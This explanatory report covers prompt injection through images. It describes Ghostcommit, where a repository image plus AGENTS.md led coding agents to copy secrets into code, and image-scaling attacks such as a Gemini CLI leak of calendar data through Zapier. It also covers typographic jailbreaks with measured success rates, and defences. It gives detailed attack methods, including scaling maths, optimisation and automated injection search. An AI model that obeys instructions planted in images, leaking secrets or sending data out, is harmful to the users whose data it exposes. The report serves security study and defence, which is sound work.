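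The researchers tried eleven combinations of coding tool and model. Cyber Security News names ten of them.

| Coding tool | Models that leaked the secrets | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | None named |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus, which wrote the secrets into the code and then deleted them |
| Claude Code | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

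Sonnet's results differed across three coding tools. In Cursor and Antigravity, it read the image and copied the secrets into the code. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, Sonnet read the same convention but refused, explaining that it would be inappropriate to leak secrets. The model was the same, so the difference must have come from the software around it, or from chance if the researchers ran each combination only once or twice. None of the three accounts gives the number of runs.

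Programmers call this surrounding software the harness. It controls which files the model receives, which project conventions the model should trust and what it may do without asking. It also supplies the developer's instructions, which can include how to treat material in a repository. The accounts don't identify which difference between the harnesses made Sonnet refuse in Claude Code, so the makers of Cursor and Antigravity know that a safer design is possible but not what to change.

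The researchers concluded that the harness affected the outcome more than the model did. The published results support a weaker version of this claim. Sonnet is the only model with reported results in all three tools, and every model named for Claude Code is Anthropic's, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini would also have refused there. The model also made a difference in Antigravity, where Opus recognised the trick after writing out the secrets and removed them before it finished, while the other three models left them in.

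The result for Opus in Claude Code is harder to interpret. Cyber Security News counts it as a refusal but also reports that Opus never engaged with the convention there. If Opus ignored AGENTS.md altogether, it may never have reached the instructions in the image, and the result would be weak evidence of how it treats text in pictures.

These results make DeepKeep's list of susceptible models less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is on that list, but it leaked secrets in Cursor and refused in Claude Code. To tell whether they are exposed to InkJect, Sonnet users would need to know which tool DeepKeep used and whether their own tool handles repository images the same way.

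Ghostcommit also depends on text, because the agent follows the picture only after reading an instruction to do so in a text file, AGENTS.md. That may explain part of its success. Zhang and colleagues found that models usually obey text more readily than images, and in Liu and colleagues' tests Gemini carried out every command on a page once the user had permitted it. AGENTS.md seems to play a similar role to that permission, since the agent treats the file as the project's own rules. An attacker who could add only a picture might have much less success, but the accounts do not report a test of the image alone.

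NSFOCUS describes Ghostcommit as the first practical attack to combine instructions in images with a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software or files that other people build on. DeepKeep arguably did this first with InkJect, which also planted an image in a repository. The attacks differ mainly in their purpose and in where the attacker puts the image. InkJect inserts a weakness into code that a developer builds using an outside repository as a reference, whereas Ghostcommit gets its files into the victim's own project and extracts secrets.

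None of the three accounts reports a response from the companies behind the coding tools. Chattopadhyay and Ediga published their example attack and built a code reviewer that examines images as well as text. It runs on a small open model, Gemma 4, and needs only one graphics card with 4 GB of memory. On 80 unseen pull requests, it caught 49 of 50 attacks, including all that used images, and wrongly flagged none of the 30 harmless requests. The same group ran the attack and designed the defence, so an attacker who knows how the reviewer works might do better. Still, the result suggests that images can be reviewed on modest hardware, and that attacks through images remained possible largely because toolmakers had chosen not to check them.

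### What a successful demonstration proves

Each of these reports shows that a product or model, in the version tested, followed an instruction in an image at least once. This is enough to refute a claim that it can't happen. When the attack also sends data out or changes code, as Rehberger's and Ghostcommit did, the report also shows that the surrounding software allowed the attack to be completed.

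A demonstration does not show how often an attack works. Suppose a model follows an instruction in an image 7.7% of the time, the rate the networking company Cisco measured for GPT-4o with readable 20-pixel text. Someone who makes twenty independent attempts has an 80% chance of at least one success to put in a video ($1 - 0.923^{20}$). The video would be genuine, even though most users who encountered the same image would get an ordinary answer.

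The reports also can't be ranked by how impressive the outcome looks. Patel, Goodside and Feldman needed the model to produce only a few words. *Repeat-After-Me*, a paper Meta published in September 2026, argues that existing image attacks are much less effective at getting leading commercial models to do materially harmful things, because these often require a long output in an exact format, such as a working tool call. Ghostcommit avoided some of this difficulty by using a coding agent, which opens files and writes code correctly as part of its normal work. The attacker could describe the task in words and leave the technical details to the agent.

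The reports also go out of date. An attack may stop working when a company changes the model, its instructions or the way its software handles images, and the company may not announce the change. A fix may also block only the version in the demonstration. Blocking images from outside servers, for example, would have stopped Rehberger's leak but not Goodside's white square. None of the reports includes a later test of the same attack, so they don't show whether the current versions of Comet, Cursor or Antigravity are still vulnerable.

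Rehberger's video showed that the leak through image links was still open six months after he had reported it. To find out whether the other weaknesses lasted as long, researchers would need to repeat each test with the same image and product, and publish the failures along with the successes.

### Attacks by real attackers

Researchers or curious users carried out all the attacks above on their own accounts or test projects. None of these sources reports a criminal using text in an image to hijack someone else's assistant. Only two accounts here describe what people have actually planted for AI systems to find, and both concern text rather than images.

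In a week-long campaign, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw attacked seven software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, including projects belonging to Microsoft, DataDog and Aqua Security. It ran its own code in at least five of them. daily.dev's summary of the campaign lists prompt injection against an AI system among the bot's five techniques, but does not mention images. The other techniques included malicious commands in file names and in the names of branches, the parallel versions of a project. In the most damaging attack, the bot stole an access token for Aqua Security's Trivy project, took over the repository and deleted years of releases. The summary does not attribute that damage to prompt injection.

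The other is *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which studies hidden text on GitHub that addresses AI agents. These agents sort newly reported problems, comment on pull requests or write code, and all of them read material that outsiders can submit. An outsider can format a message so that part of it is hidden when a project's maintainer views the page but remains in the source that the maintainer's agent reads. GitHub removes styling that would hide text in a project's introductory page, but some package registries and documentation sites keep it, so text that is visible on GitHub can be hidden on those sites.

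Real attackers may have little reason to use images while hidden text still works. Text is easier to write and fits in a comment or a file name. In most comparisons so far, models have also followed instructions in text more often than instructions in images. In Ghostcommit, the researchers turned to an image only after automatic reviewers had caught their plain-text version. Better text filters could push attackers to do the same.

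The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Investigators can quickly search millions of files for suspicious sentences, but they will miss any inside images unless they also read the images. A victim who discovers months after a Ghostcommit attack that their keys were stolen would have to trace a list of numbers in code their own agent wrote back through a convention file to an image that nobody had opened.

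## Demonstrations on released products: text that appears when an image is shrunk

An image-scaling attack hides an instruction in a large image so that it becomes readable only in the smaller copy a product makes for its model. The original contains only scattered altered pixels, which form words when software shrinks the image, whereas in the demonstrations above the words were already in the original, even if they were faint or nobody opened the file. Researchers first used this technique to fool image classifiers. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used it to make Google's Gemini leak a user's calendar, as described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*.

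### How shrinking can create a new picture

Suppose a product reduces an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000. Each pixel in the small copy then stands for a block of 4 by 4 pixels in the original. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one of those 16 pixels and discards the other 15.

An attacker could make the original black, except for one white pixel in each block. Inside the letters of a hidden message, the white pixel sits where the software will copy it, and everywhere else it sits one pixel to the side. All the blocks have the same average brightness, so the original looks evenly dark grey from a normal distance. The small copy shows white letters on a black background.

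Engineers call this effect aliasing. Capturing a repeating pattern takes at least two samples per repeat, so software that samples every fourth pixel can't capture stripes that repeat more often than every eight pixels. Finer patterns can come out as different, coarser ones, and an attacker who knows where the samples fall can choose which coarser pattern appears. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified aliasing as the root cause of scaling attacks.

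Better methods blend several input pixels, which reduces aliasing but doesn't always prevent it. If $s_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of the original, the output pixel is a weighted sum,

$$d = \sum_{i,j} w_i\, w_j\, s_{ij},$$

with weights that depend on how far each pixel is from the sampling point. Bilinear shrinking normally uses the two closest pixels along each axis, and bicubic shrinking uses four. The bicubic weights follow a cubic curve whose shape depends on one coefficient. OpenCV, a widely used image library, sets it to −0.75, according to a copy of its source code in Mbed's *gr-peach-opencv-project*. Modular's *cubic_kernel* documentation gives the same value for OpenCV and for PyTorch, a machine-learning framework.

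OpenCV also keeps the centres of the two images aligned, as *Introduction to Bicubic Interpolation for Implementation Engineers* (2026) explains. When an image shrinks by a factor of 4, the sampling point therefore falls midway between the two central pixels of each block. The four pixels along an axis are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 pixels away from it, and their weights are

$$-0.094,\quad 0.594,\quad 0.594,\quad -0.094.$$

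Each of the four central pixels in a block has a weight of 0.594 × 0.594, or about 0.353. If an attacker raises those four by 100 brightness levels (out of 255), the block's average rises by only 25 levels, but the output pixel rises by about 141. The combined weight of the central pixels is above 1 because the outer pixels have negative weights along each axis, which helps keep ordinary photographs sharp.

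An attacker can do better still by also darkening some of the outer pixels. The table shows the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared pixel changes, that raises an output pixel by 100 levels when an image shrinks by a factor of 4. The calculation ignores the limits of 0 and 255 on pixel values. Area scaling, in the last row, gives all the pixels in a block equal weight.

| Method | Pixels used, out of 16 | Largest change to any pixel | Change in the block's average |
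|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 100 levels | 6 levels |
| Bilinear | 4 | 100 levels | 25 levels |
| Bicubic (coefficient −0.75) | 16 | 68 levels | 12 levels |
| Area | 16 | 100 levels | 100 levels |

Area scaling sets each output pixel to the average of a block of pixels in the original, so anything that appears in the small copy is also visible to a person looking at the original from a distance. With the other three methods, the output pixel can differ from the block's average.

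A small change in the average doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice. In one example, Quiring and colleagues shrank images by a factor of 4 with a method that used four pixels along each axis, as bicubic shrinking does. The attack had to change every pixel, and the hidden picture showed through. But an attacker can simply start with a larger image. If the software shrinks an image by a factor of $\beta$ and uses $\sigma$ pixels along each axis, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

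$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

For bicubic shrinking by a factor of 8, this is a quarter. The attacker can then leave at least three-quarters of the image untouched.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack. In one example, a 672-by-224-pixel picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when software reduced it to 224 by 224.

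The researchers treated this as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a source image $S$ that people should see and a smaller target image $T$ that the model should receive, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other:

$$\min_\Delta \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S + \Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Under this condition, no pixel in the small copy may differ from the target by more than $\varepsilon$, which Xiao and colleagues set at 1% of the brightness range. Common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then the other, so two fixed matrices describe the whole operation, $\mathrm{scale}(X) = L X R$. This lets the attacker solve the problem one column or row at a time. The researchers found the matrices without reading any source code by shrinking an image that was black except for a white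 diagonal and reading the weights off the result.

The attacker needs to know only the shrinking method and the final size, and nothing about the AI model. Xiao and colleagues worked out both for four commercial image-recognition services. They tested 100 possible sizes, two software libraries and three shrinking methods, which made 600 combinations. Each test image hid four animals, each of which would appear under only one combination, so 150 images covered all 600. The test took at most several minutes.

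They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business) and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for every photograph. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. When the paper appeared, the three Chinese companies had confirmed the problem and were working on a fix. Microsoft had acknowledged it and was discussing solutions with the researchers.

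Quiring and colleagues tested whether people would notice such attacks by asking 36 participants what they could see in the manipulated images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the image shrank by a factor of more than 5. With the bilinear and bicubic methods of Pillow, a popular Python library, they always noticed. Pillow uses more input pixels the more it shrinks an image, so it never skips any. A product that uses "bicubic" shrinking can therefore be easy or hard to attack, depending on which library it uses.

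Other early research used hidden images to corrupt a model's training data, as in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020). In all these attacks, the hidden picture made a classifier give a wrong label. A vision-language model can also read text, so an attacker can hide a sentence instead of a picture. A sentence may be easier to hide because it only has to be legible.

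### The Gemini calendar leak

Newer models usually accept images of different sizes, but Trail of Bits noticed that the software around them often still shrinks large images. The company had to identify the shrinking method separately for each product, because even libraries that use the same method differ in how they smooth and align pixels.

Trail of Bits used test images, including checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges, to work out how a system shrank images. Each shrinking method leaves its own flaws in these patterns, such as a blurred edge, a bright halo next to an edge, or false stripes in place of fine lines. These flaws usually gave the company enough information to pick a suitable attack.

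The attack on bicubic shrinking starts with a picture that has large dark areas. The attacker leaves the pixels that will form the letters mostly unchanged and brightens selected pixels around them, using least-squares optimisation to push the background of the small copy towards red. When the product shrinks the picture, the dark area becomes red with black letters on it. This is easier than reproducing a whole photograph, as Xiao and colleagues did, because the small copy only needs enough contrast to be readable. Trail of Bits released Anamorpher, a tool that makes such images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic shrinking.

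The attack worked on several products:

- Gemini's website, and its programming interface when used through a command-line tool called llm
- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for working with Gemini
- Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original image while the model received a shrunken copy, so a user who checked the image on the screen would not have seen the text that appeared in the copy.

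Trail of Bits describes real harm only for Gemini CLI. The tester had connected it to Zapier, which links an assistant to other applications such as calendars and email. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking image, the program shrank it without showing a preview. The model followed the hidden instructions and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

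The program did all of this without the user's approval because Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which set an option called "trust" to true and so approved every tool call automatically. With that option off, nothing would have been sent unless the user approved it. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to people who use that configuration, not to everyone who uploads an image to Gemini.

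In its post, Trail of Bits doesn't report success rates, how many images failed before one worked, how much each product shrank the images, or whether it asked anyone unfamiliar with the attack to look for the hidden text. The result on Genspark shows that the problem wasn't limited to Google's own software, but the list doesn't show which product was the most vulnerable.

SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reported the findings without running its own test. Neither account includes a statement from Google, so neither shows whether the company has since changed how its products shrink images. An AI Tinkerers event page announces a live repeat of the calendar leak, but the speaker was one of the two people who built Anamorpher. A repeat by an independent team using the same products would be better evidence.

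### Later experiments

Two later papers measured success rates for related attacks, though neither repeated the one by Trail of Bits.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to automate the attack with feedback from the model. Their program adds random noise to an image, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the answer and adjusts the noise for the next attempt. They used 20 images and report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another.

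These figures are weak evidence. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, but neither number appears in the results section. The first search method took 23 rounds on average to succeed, and each round queries the model, yet the paper reports only about 12 queries per trial. The paper also doesn't report whether the same images worked without shrinking. If they did, the noise may have confused the model directly, with shrinking contributing little.

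Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, did make that comparison. They used an image generator to draw scenes full of fine texture, such as leaves, woven cloth or reptile scales, with letter shapes worked into the texture. At full size, 512 by 512 pixels, the detail obscures the letters. Shrinking the image removes the detail and leaves the letters, much as a mosaic becomes clearer from across the room. This is nearly the reverse of aliasing, because the letters are already present in the full-size image as a coarse pattern.

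The researchers made 300 images and asked four models to describe each one and report any text in it. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction in the small copy but not in the original. The average success rate depended heavily on the size of the copy:

| Size of the small copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
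| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The products whose limits are public send their models much larger images than this, so the attack would matter mainly for software that makes tiny thumbnails. The researchers claim only that the models didn't report the letters at full size, not that the letters are invisible to people.

When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages and sent AI agents to them, Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 68% of cases but took a related action in 4%. GPT-4o detected it in 30% and acted in just under 4%. Images from a simpler baseline method led to such actions in about 2% of cases, a difference of a few images for each agent.

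### Keeping the original size

Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. A scaling attack cannot work if the model receives the same pixels the user sees.

Some products already come close to this. By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would process an image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels at full size, since it needs only about half the permitted number of patches. Under Anthropic's published limits, the same image would shrink by a factor of about 2 for recent Claude models and 3.7 for earlier ones. Most of Quiring and colleagues' participants missed the hidden picture when the image shrank by a factor of more than 5. To reach that factor with a recent Claude model, an attacker would need a square image about 9,700 pixels wide, if the service accepted one. But an application that shrinks images itself to save money would still be exposed.

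Keeping images at full size could also make a model more vulnerable to commands in small print, since Qwen followed more planted commands when Liu and colleagues gave it wider page images.

### Showing the user what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends that any product that has to shrink an image show the user the result, including in command-line tools. In the calendar attack, a preview would have shown black letters on a red background. The preview would have to appear before the model processes the image, because a tool call can send data out within seconds.

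The preview must also contain exactly the pixels that the model receives. Web browsers resize images too, and Xiao and colleagues made a picture whose content could change when a browser displayed it at a different size. If a product lets the browser shrink the original for display, the user could therefore see a different image from the one the product's software sends to the model.

Previews can't help if nobody looks at them. A coding agent that opens an image in a repository, as in Ghostcommit, doesn't show it to anyone, and a user who uploads fifty photographs is unlikely to check every preview.

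### Smoother shrinking

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which uses every pixel equally. The attacks they designed to defeat it always produced the intended small image, but overwrote so much of the original that the hidden picture became visible. Attacks adapted to Pillow's smoother methods failed in almost every case.

For products that need to keep a vulnerable scaling method, the researchers designed a filter that cleans the image first. It finds the pixels that the software will use to shrink the image and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the software will also use. An attacker would have to change a large share of the neighbours to control the median, and participants in a second study noticed the vast majority of attacks that did this. On photographs that hid another picture, the filter restored the correct label in at least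 99.6% of cases.

According to *Decamouflage* (2020), the reconstruction can degrade image quality, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes two techniques for getting around these defences. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable downscaling method, partly because attacks aren't limited to the three methods its tool supports.

Both recommendations make some sense. Area scaling removes most of the attacker's advantage with few drawbacks, so a developer who has to shrink images has good reason to use it. But Quiring and colleagues tested it with a classifier that recognised objects, and faint traces of the hidden picture remained, though they didn't fool the classifier. GPT-4 could read Goodside's almost invisible lettering, so a model might also be able to read faint traces of a sentence, but none of these studies tested that.

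Smoothing also doesn't stop attacks in which the letters are already present as a coarse pattern. Zhao and colleagues tried area scaling, a median filter, blurring and JPEG compression on 100 of their images. The attack succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence and in 67 to 69% with one.

### Comparing sizes

A program can also look for the attack by comparing an image with smaller versions of it. Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of brightness before and after shrinking. The similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture of a sheep and 0.50 for the version with a hidden wolf. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) developed better tests and found that these reliably caught attacks that replaced the whole image, even when the attacker knew about the tests. Detection was also strong when the attack changed only a small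 part of the image, which is probably closer to a line of hidden text. Unlike a filter, a detector can reveal that someone attempted an attack and help identify the attacker.

Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a detector for hidden text. A model reads the image at full size and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three shrinking methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the full-size version appears consistently in the smaller ones. It reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images and rejected none of 70 harmless ones. When the researchers retrained the attack to evade ScaleGuard, the detector reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15% on 40 new images. Reading every image ten times would be expensive for a popular product, and the researchers don't report how long it takes.

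### Asking before sensitive actions

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. This would have interrupted the calendar leak even though the model had already followed the instruction. Because the defence doesn't depend on how the instruction is delivered, it would work equally well against faint letters or a spoken command.

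Confirmation helps only if the user understands the request, though. Most people would probably be suspicious of a request to send calendar data to an unfamiliar address, but they might not be suspicious of a request to "run Zapier". Confirmation also doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants to change the assistant's answer. If shrinking an image of a résumé revealed an instruction to recommend the candidate, the assistant could follow it without a tool call, and the recruiter would receive the recommendation without any warning.

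## Controlled tests of readable text in images

Researchers measure how often a model follows text in images by putting the text in many images under the same conditions and counting both successes and failures. The rates they report range from zero to 100%, largely because they tested different models and asked them to do very different things.

### Labels that fooled CLIP

The first tests of this kind used labels rather than instructions. OpenAI's researchers described them in the 2021 paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches each caption on a list. When they printed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's article *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP also identified an apple with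 a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and that OpenAI blamed the weakness on CLIP's training with images and text together.

CLIP labeled the picture "iPod" because the written word made it a better match for that caption, not because CLIP was following an instruction. An assistant built on a language model can also follow written instructions, so later researchers put commands in images instead of labels.

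### Commands in photographs

Nagaraja and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and planted a written instruction to ignore the photograph and output a fixed string. They sent each photograph to GPT-4-turbo five times per setting. They don't state how many photographs they used, but they made 800 queries at each type size, across eight wordings. At five queries per photograph for each wording, that would mean only 20 photographs.

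The researchers first tested visible text in neon purple letters. To conceal the text, they used a program that divides a photograph into regions such as pavement, water and sky, picked a large, uniform region, and matched the letters to its colour. When they blended each pixel of the letters with the pixel beneath it, the model followed the text in at most 10% of trials. Colouring each letter to match the patch behind it, with a slight change in brightness, worked in up to 19% of trials, or 25% when they spread the text over several regions. Using one colour for all the letters, 20 brightness levels above the region's average, raised the rate to 41%. The rate reached 64% when the text also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them.

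The 64% is therefore the highest rate among the many settings tested, not a typical rate for hidden text. The researchers also don't report asking anyone to look for the words, so it isn't clear how many people would have missed them.

To keep the planted text hard to see, Ruizhe Zhu's *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* capped the change to any pixel's colour values at 8, 16 or 32 levels out of 255. Zhu's program finds the areas with the most even colour and draws the letters there by shifting pixels by the full amount allowed. The test used 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Llava-Next-72B, an open model, had to choose each animal's breed from four options, and it was right 91% of the time without an attack. The planted text told it to give one particular wrong answer.

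Zhu compared this with adversarial perturbations under the same limits. Zhu computed the perturbations on a related model with 7 billion parameters, because using one with 72 billion would have taken too much computing power, and relied on them also working on the larger model. The table shows how often Llava-Next-72B gave the attacker's answer, using the best result for each method.

| Largest change to a colour value | Planted text | Perturbation of the original image | Perturbation of the image after preprocessing |
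|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 37.6% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| 16 levels | 65.4% | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| 32 levels | 76.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

If the model's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have given the attacker's answer about 3% of the time without an attack, so the perturbations of the original images achieved almost nothing. *Pixels still beat text*, an earlier comparison on CLIP, found that altered pixels worked better than handwritten labels, but there the attacker could calculate the changes on CLIP itself. Text is the better choice for an attacker who can't run calculations on the target model.

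### Web agents and medical images

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, tested web agents on 77 adversarial tasks across three test sites: classified ads, a shop and a discussion forum. The attacker, such as a dishonest seller, can change only the pictures of their own products. In some tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent report a wrong price or email address. In others, the attacker tried to make it add an item to the basket or post a comment.

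A search program chose the position, size, colour, contrast, transparency and line breaks of the planted text. For every candidate image $I'$, several vision-language models wrote a description $C_i$, and the program looked for the image with the lowest value of

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(P, C_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(I, I').$$

The first term rewards images whose descriptions are close in meaning to the planted prompt $P$. LPIPS estimates how different a person would find the altered image from the original $I$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to concealment. A language model then rewrote the wording up to 20 times, guided by the agent's reactions and a library of earlier successes.

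When the attacker could change only images, the attack succeeded in 45% of tasks on GPT-4o, 44% on GPT-4V, 43% on GPT-4o-mini, 37% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31% on Claude 3 Opus. An attack counted as successful only if it worked in all three trials, so a single attempt would have worked at least that often. When the attacker could also change the text the agent received, the rates rose to 52–75%.

The image-only figures might overstate how often an agent would follow planted words if it saw only the screenshot. The agents received a written description of each picture on the page, produced by the same model that ran the agent. If the description repeated the planted words, the agent got them as text, which models usually follow more readily. The search also selected for images that had this effect.

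Some of the successes may also not be hijacking in any strong sense. The attack made agents report a wrong email address in 65% of cases. One method it produced was to print a false address in the style of an ordinary contact notice, and a person reading that notice might have copied the address too.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the images, while a planted instruction told the model to describe the organ and say it looked healthy. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more of the cancers than they did without the instruction.

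| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The second column overstates the effect of the planted text, because the models missed many cancers without any attack. Clusmann and colleagues put the instruction in the user's typed prompt, in the medical image, or in another image just before it, and the column averages over all three methods. Putting it in the earlier image did the least harm. Because every patient had cancer, the test couldn't show whether planted text would also make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

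### Tests on models from 2026

GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, and the models in the web-agent and cancer studies are old too. *Repeat-After-Me* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, though their makers have since released newer models. It added one line of text to the top of 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question about its contents. In one test, the attack succeeded if the model called a particular tool with exactly the right arguments. In another, it succeeded if the model revealed a personal detail that the system prompt told it to keep private.

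When the line described the attacker's task in ordinary language, it produced the tool call in 0% of cases on Claude, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini. It never extracted the personal detail from any of the three. The researchers then tried a line that asked the model to start its reply with the opening words of the response they wanted. This request conflicts less with the user's, because the model can produce those words and still answer the user's question. With one attempt per document, the new wording produced the tool call in 4% of cases on Claude, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini.

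The rates were much higher when another model, Claude Opus 4.6, revised the line after each failure, for up to 1,600 queries per document. The tool call then succeeded for 47% of documents on both Claude and GPT-5.5 and 85% on Gemini. The personal detail leaked in 90% of cases on Claude and 99% on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

The 47% for GPT-5.5 is the share of documents for which a long search found at least one line that worked, not the success rate of an ordinary malicious image. On Claude, successful searches took a median of 17 rounds of 32 candidates each, and a company might notice someone sending hundreds of similar images. But an attacker can search in advance. When the researchers put finished lines on different documents with different questions, the lines still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Lines tuned on Claude worked on the other two models in 20% and 39%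 of cases.

### What raises or lowers the rate

The same paper shows how much the line's appearance matters. The first row below is the standard version, in type just large enough to fill one line, and each other row changes one feature. The figures are for tool calls.

| Version of the planted line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at the top | 47% | 47% | 85% |
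| In the centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| On the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| On the right | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| 8-pixel type | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 16-pixel type | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| Background close to the page colour | 0% | 0% | 77% |

**Larger type** increases compliance mainly until the model can read the words. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into images at twelve type sizes and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. With 6-pixel type, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1% of the requests and Mistral Large 3 with 15%. At 10 pixels the rates were 22% and 74%, and larger type did not clearly raise them further. Heavy blurring cut Claude's rate from 18% to under 1%, and tilting the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for both models.

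The user in that test asked the model to follow the instructions in the image, so the test measured jailbreaks. The 7.7% for GPT-4o in an earlier section comes from the same experiment and partly reflects the model's refusal of harmful requests, so GPT-4o might follow a harmless planted command more often.

Fainter text usually fails more often, but contrast affects some models much more than others. In the cancer study, fainter letters left GPT-4o and Reka Core about as vulnerable as before. The share of cancers that Claude 3 Opus missed fell from 69% to 14%, below the 35% it missed without an attack. Faint text is very unlikely to have improved the model's ability to detect cancer, so the difference between 14% and 35% is probably noise from testing only 18 images.

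The best **position** for the injected text differs between studies. Nagaraja and colleagues had the most success at the top right and bottom middle of photographs. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the top of the page was best for all three models, but the search had tuned the lines for that position, which may exaggerate its advantage. An attacker who knows the target can test several positions, and otherwise can repeat the text. In Zhu's test with the smallest pixel changes, printing the command eight times instead of once raised the success rate from 27% to 38%. With larger changes, eight copies did no better than four, possibly because the copies interfered with each other.

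**Wording** can matter as much as appearance. Nagaraja and colleagues found two wordings that never failed in visible letters, and at least one of them repeated the command several times. In *Repeat-After-Me*, replacing a description of the task with the opening words of the reply raised the average success rate on six models from 9% to 32%, though GPT-5.5 became slightly less likely to comply.

The user's question determines what the planted text has to compete with. Nagaraja and colleagues' tests included no question, so the planted text had no competition. In Zhu's test, the planted text competed with the picture but fitted the question, because the user asked for a breed and the text named one. It is harder to get a model to make a tool call when the user has asked about a document, because the call has nothing to do with the question. This is probably one reason ordinary commands scored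 so much lower in *Repeat-After-Me* than in the older tests.

### Are better readers easier to hijack?

A model has to read an instruction before it can follow it, so better reading could make a model more vulnerable. Zhu's tiger test, in which only the larger models followed the instruction, seems to support this. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found a similar jump within one model family. The versions of LLaVA-v1.6 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters never followed the planted text, but the 72-billion version followed it in up to 69% of cases. That rate fell to 2% with the smallest type and to 25% when the letters were three-quarters transparent.

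But the smaller models in Zhu's test could also read the text. Zhu concluded that larger models are better at following instructions, which is a different skill from reading. The test is weak evidence on its own because it used only one picture with two commands, though GPT-5-nano also read many planted commands without obeying them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues offer better evidence that legibility matters within a single model. They used two separate programs to measure the distance between the numerical representation of an image of words and that of the same words as text. Across the twelve type sizes, the attack worked more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. However, type size affects both the distance and the attack's success, so the correlations may show little more than that models follow text they can read.

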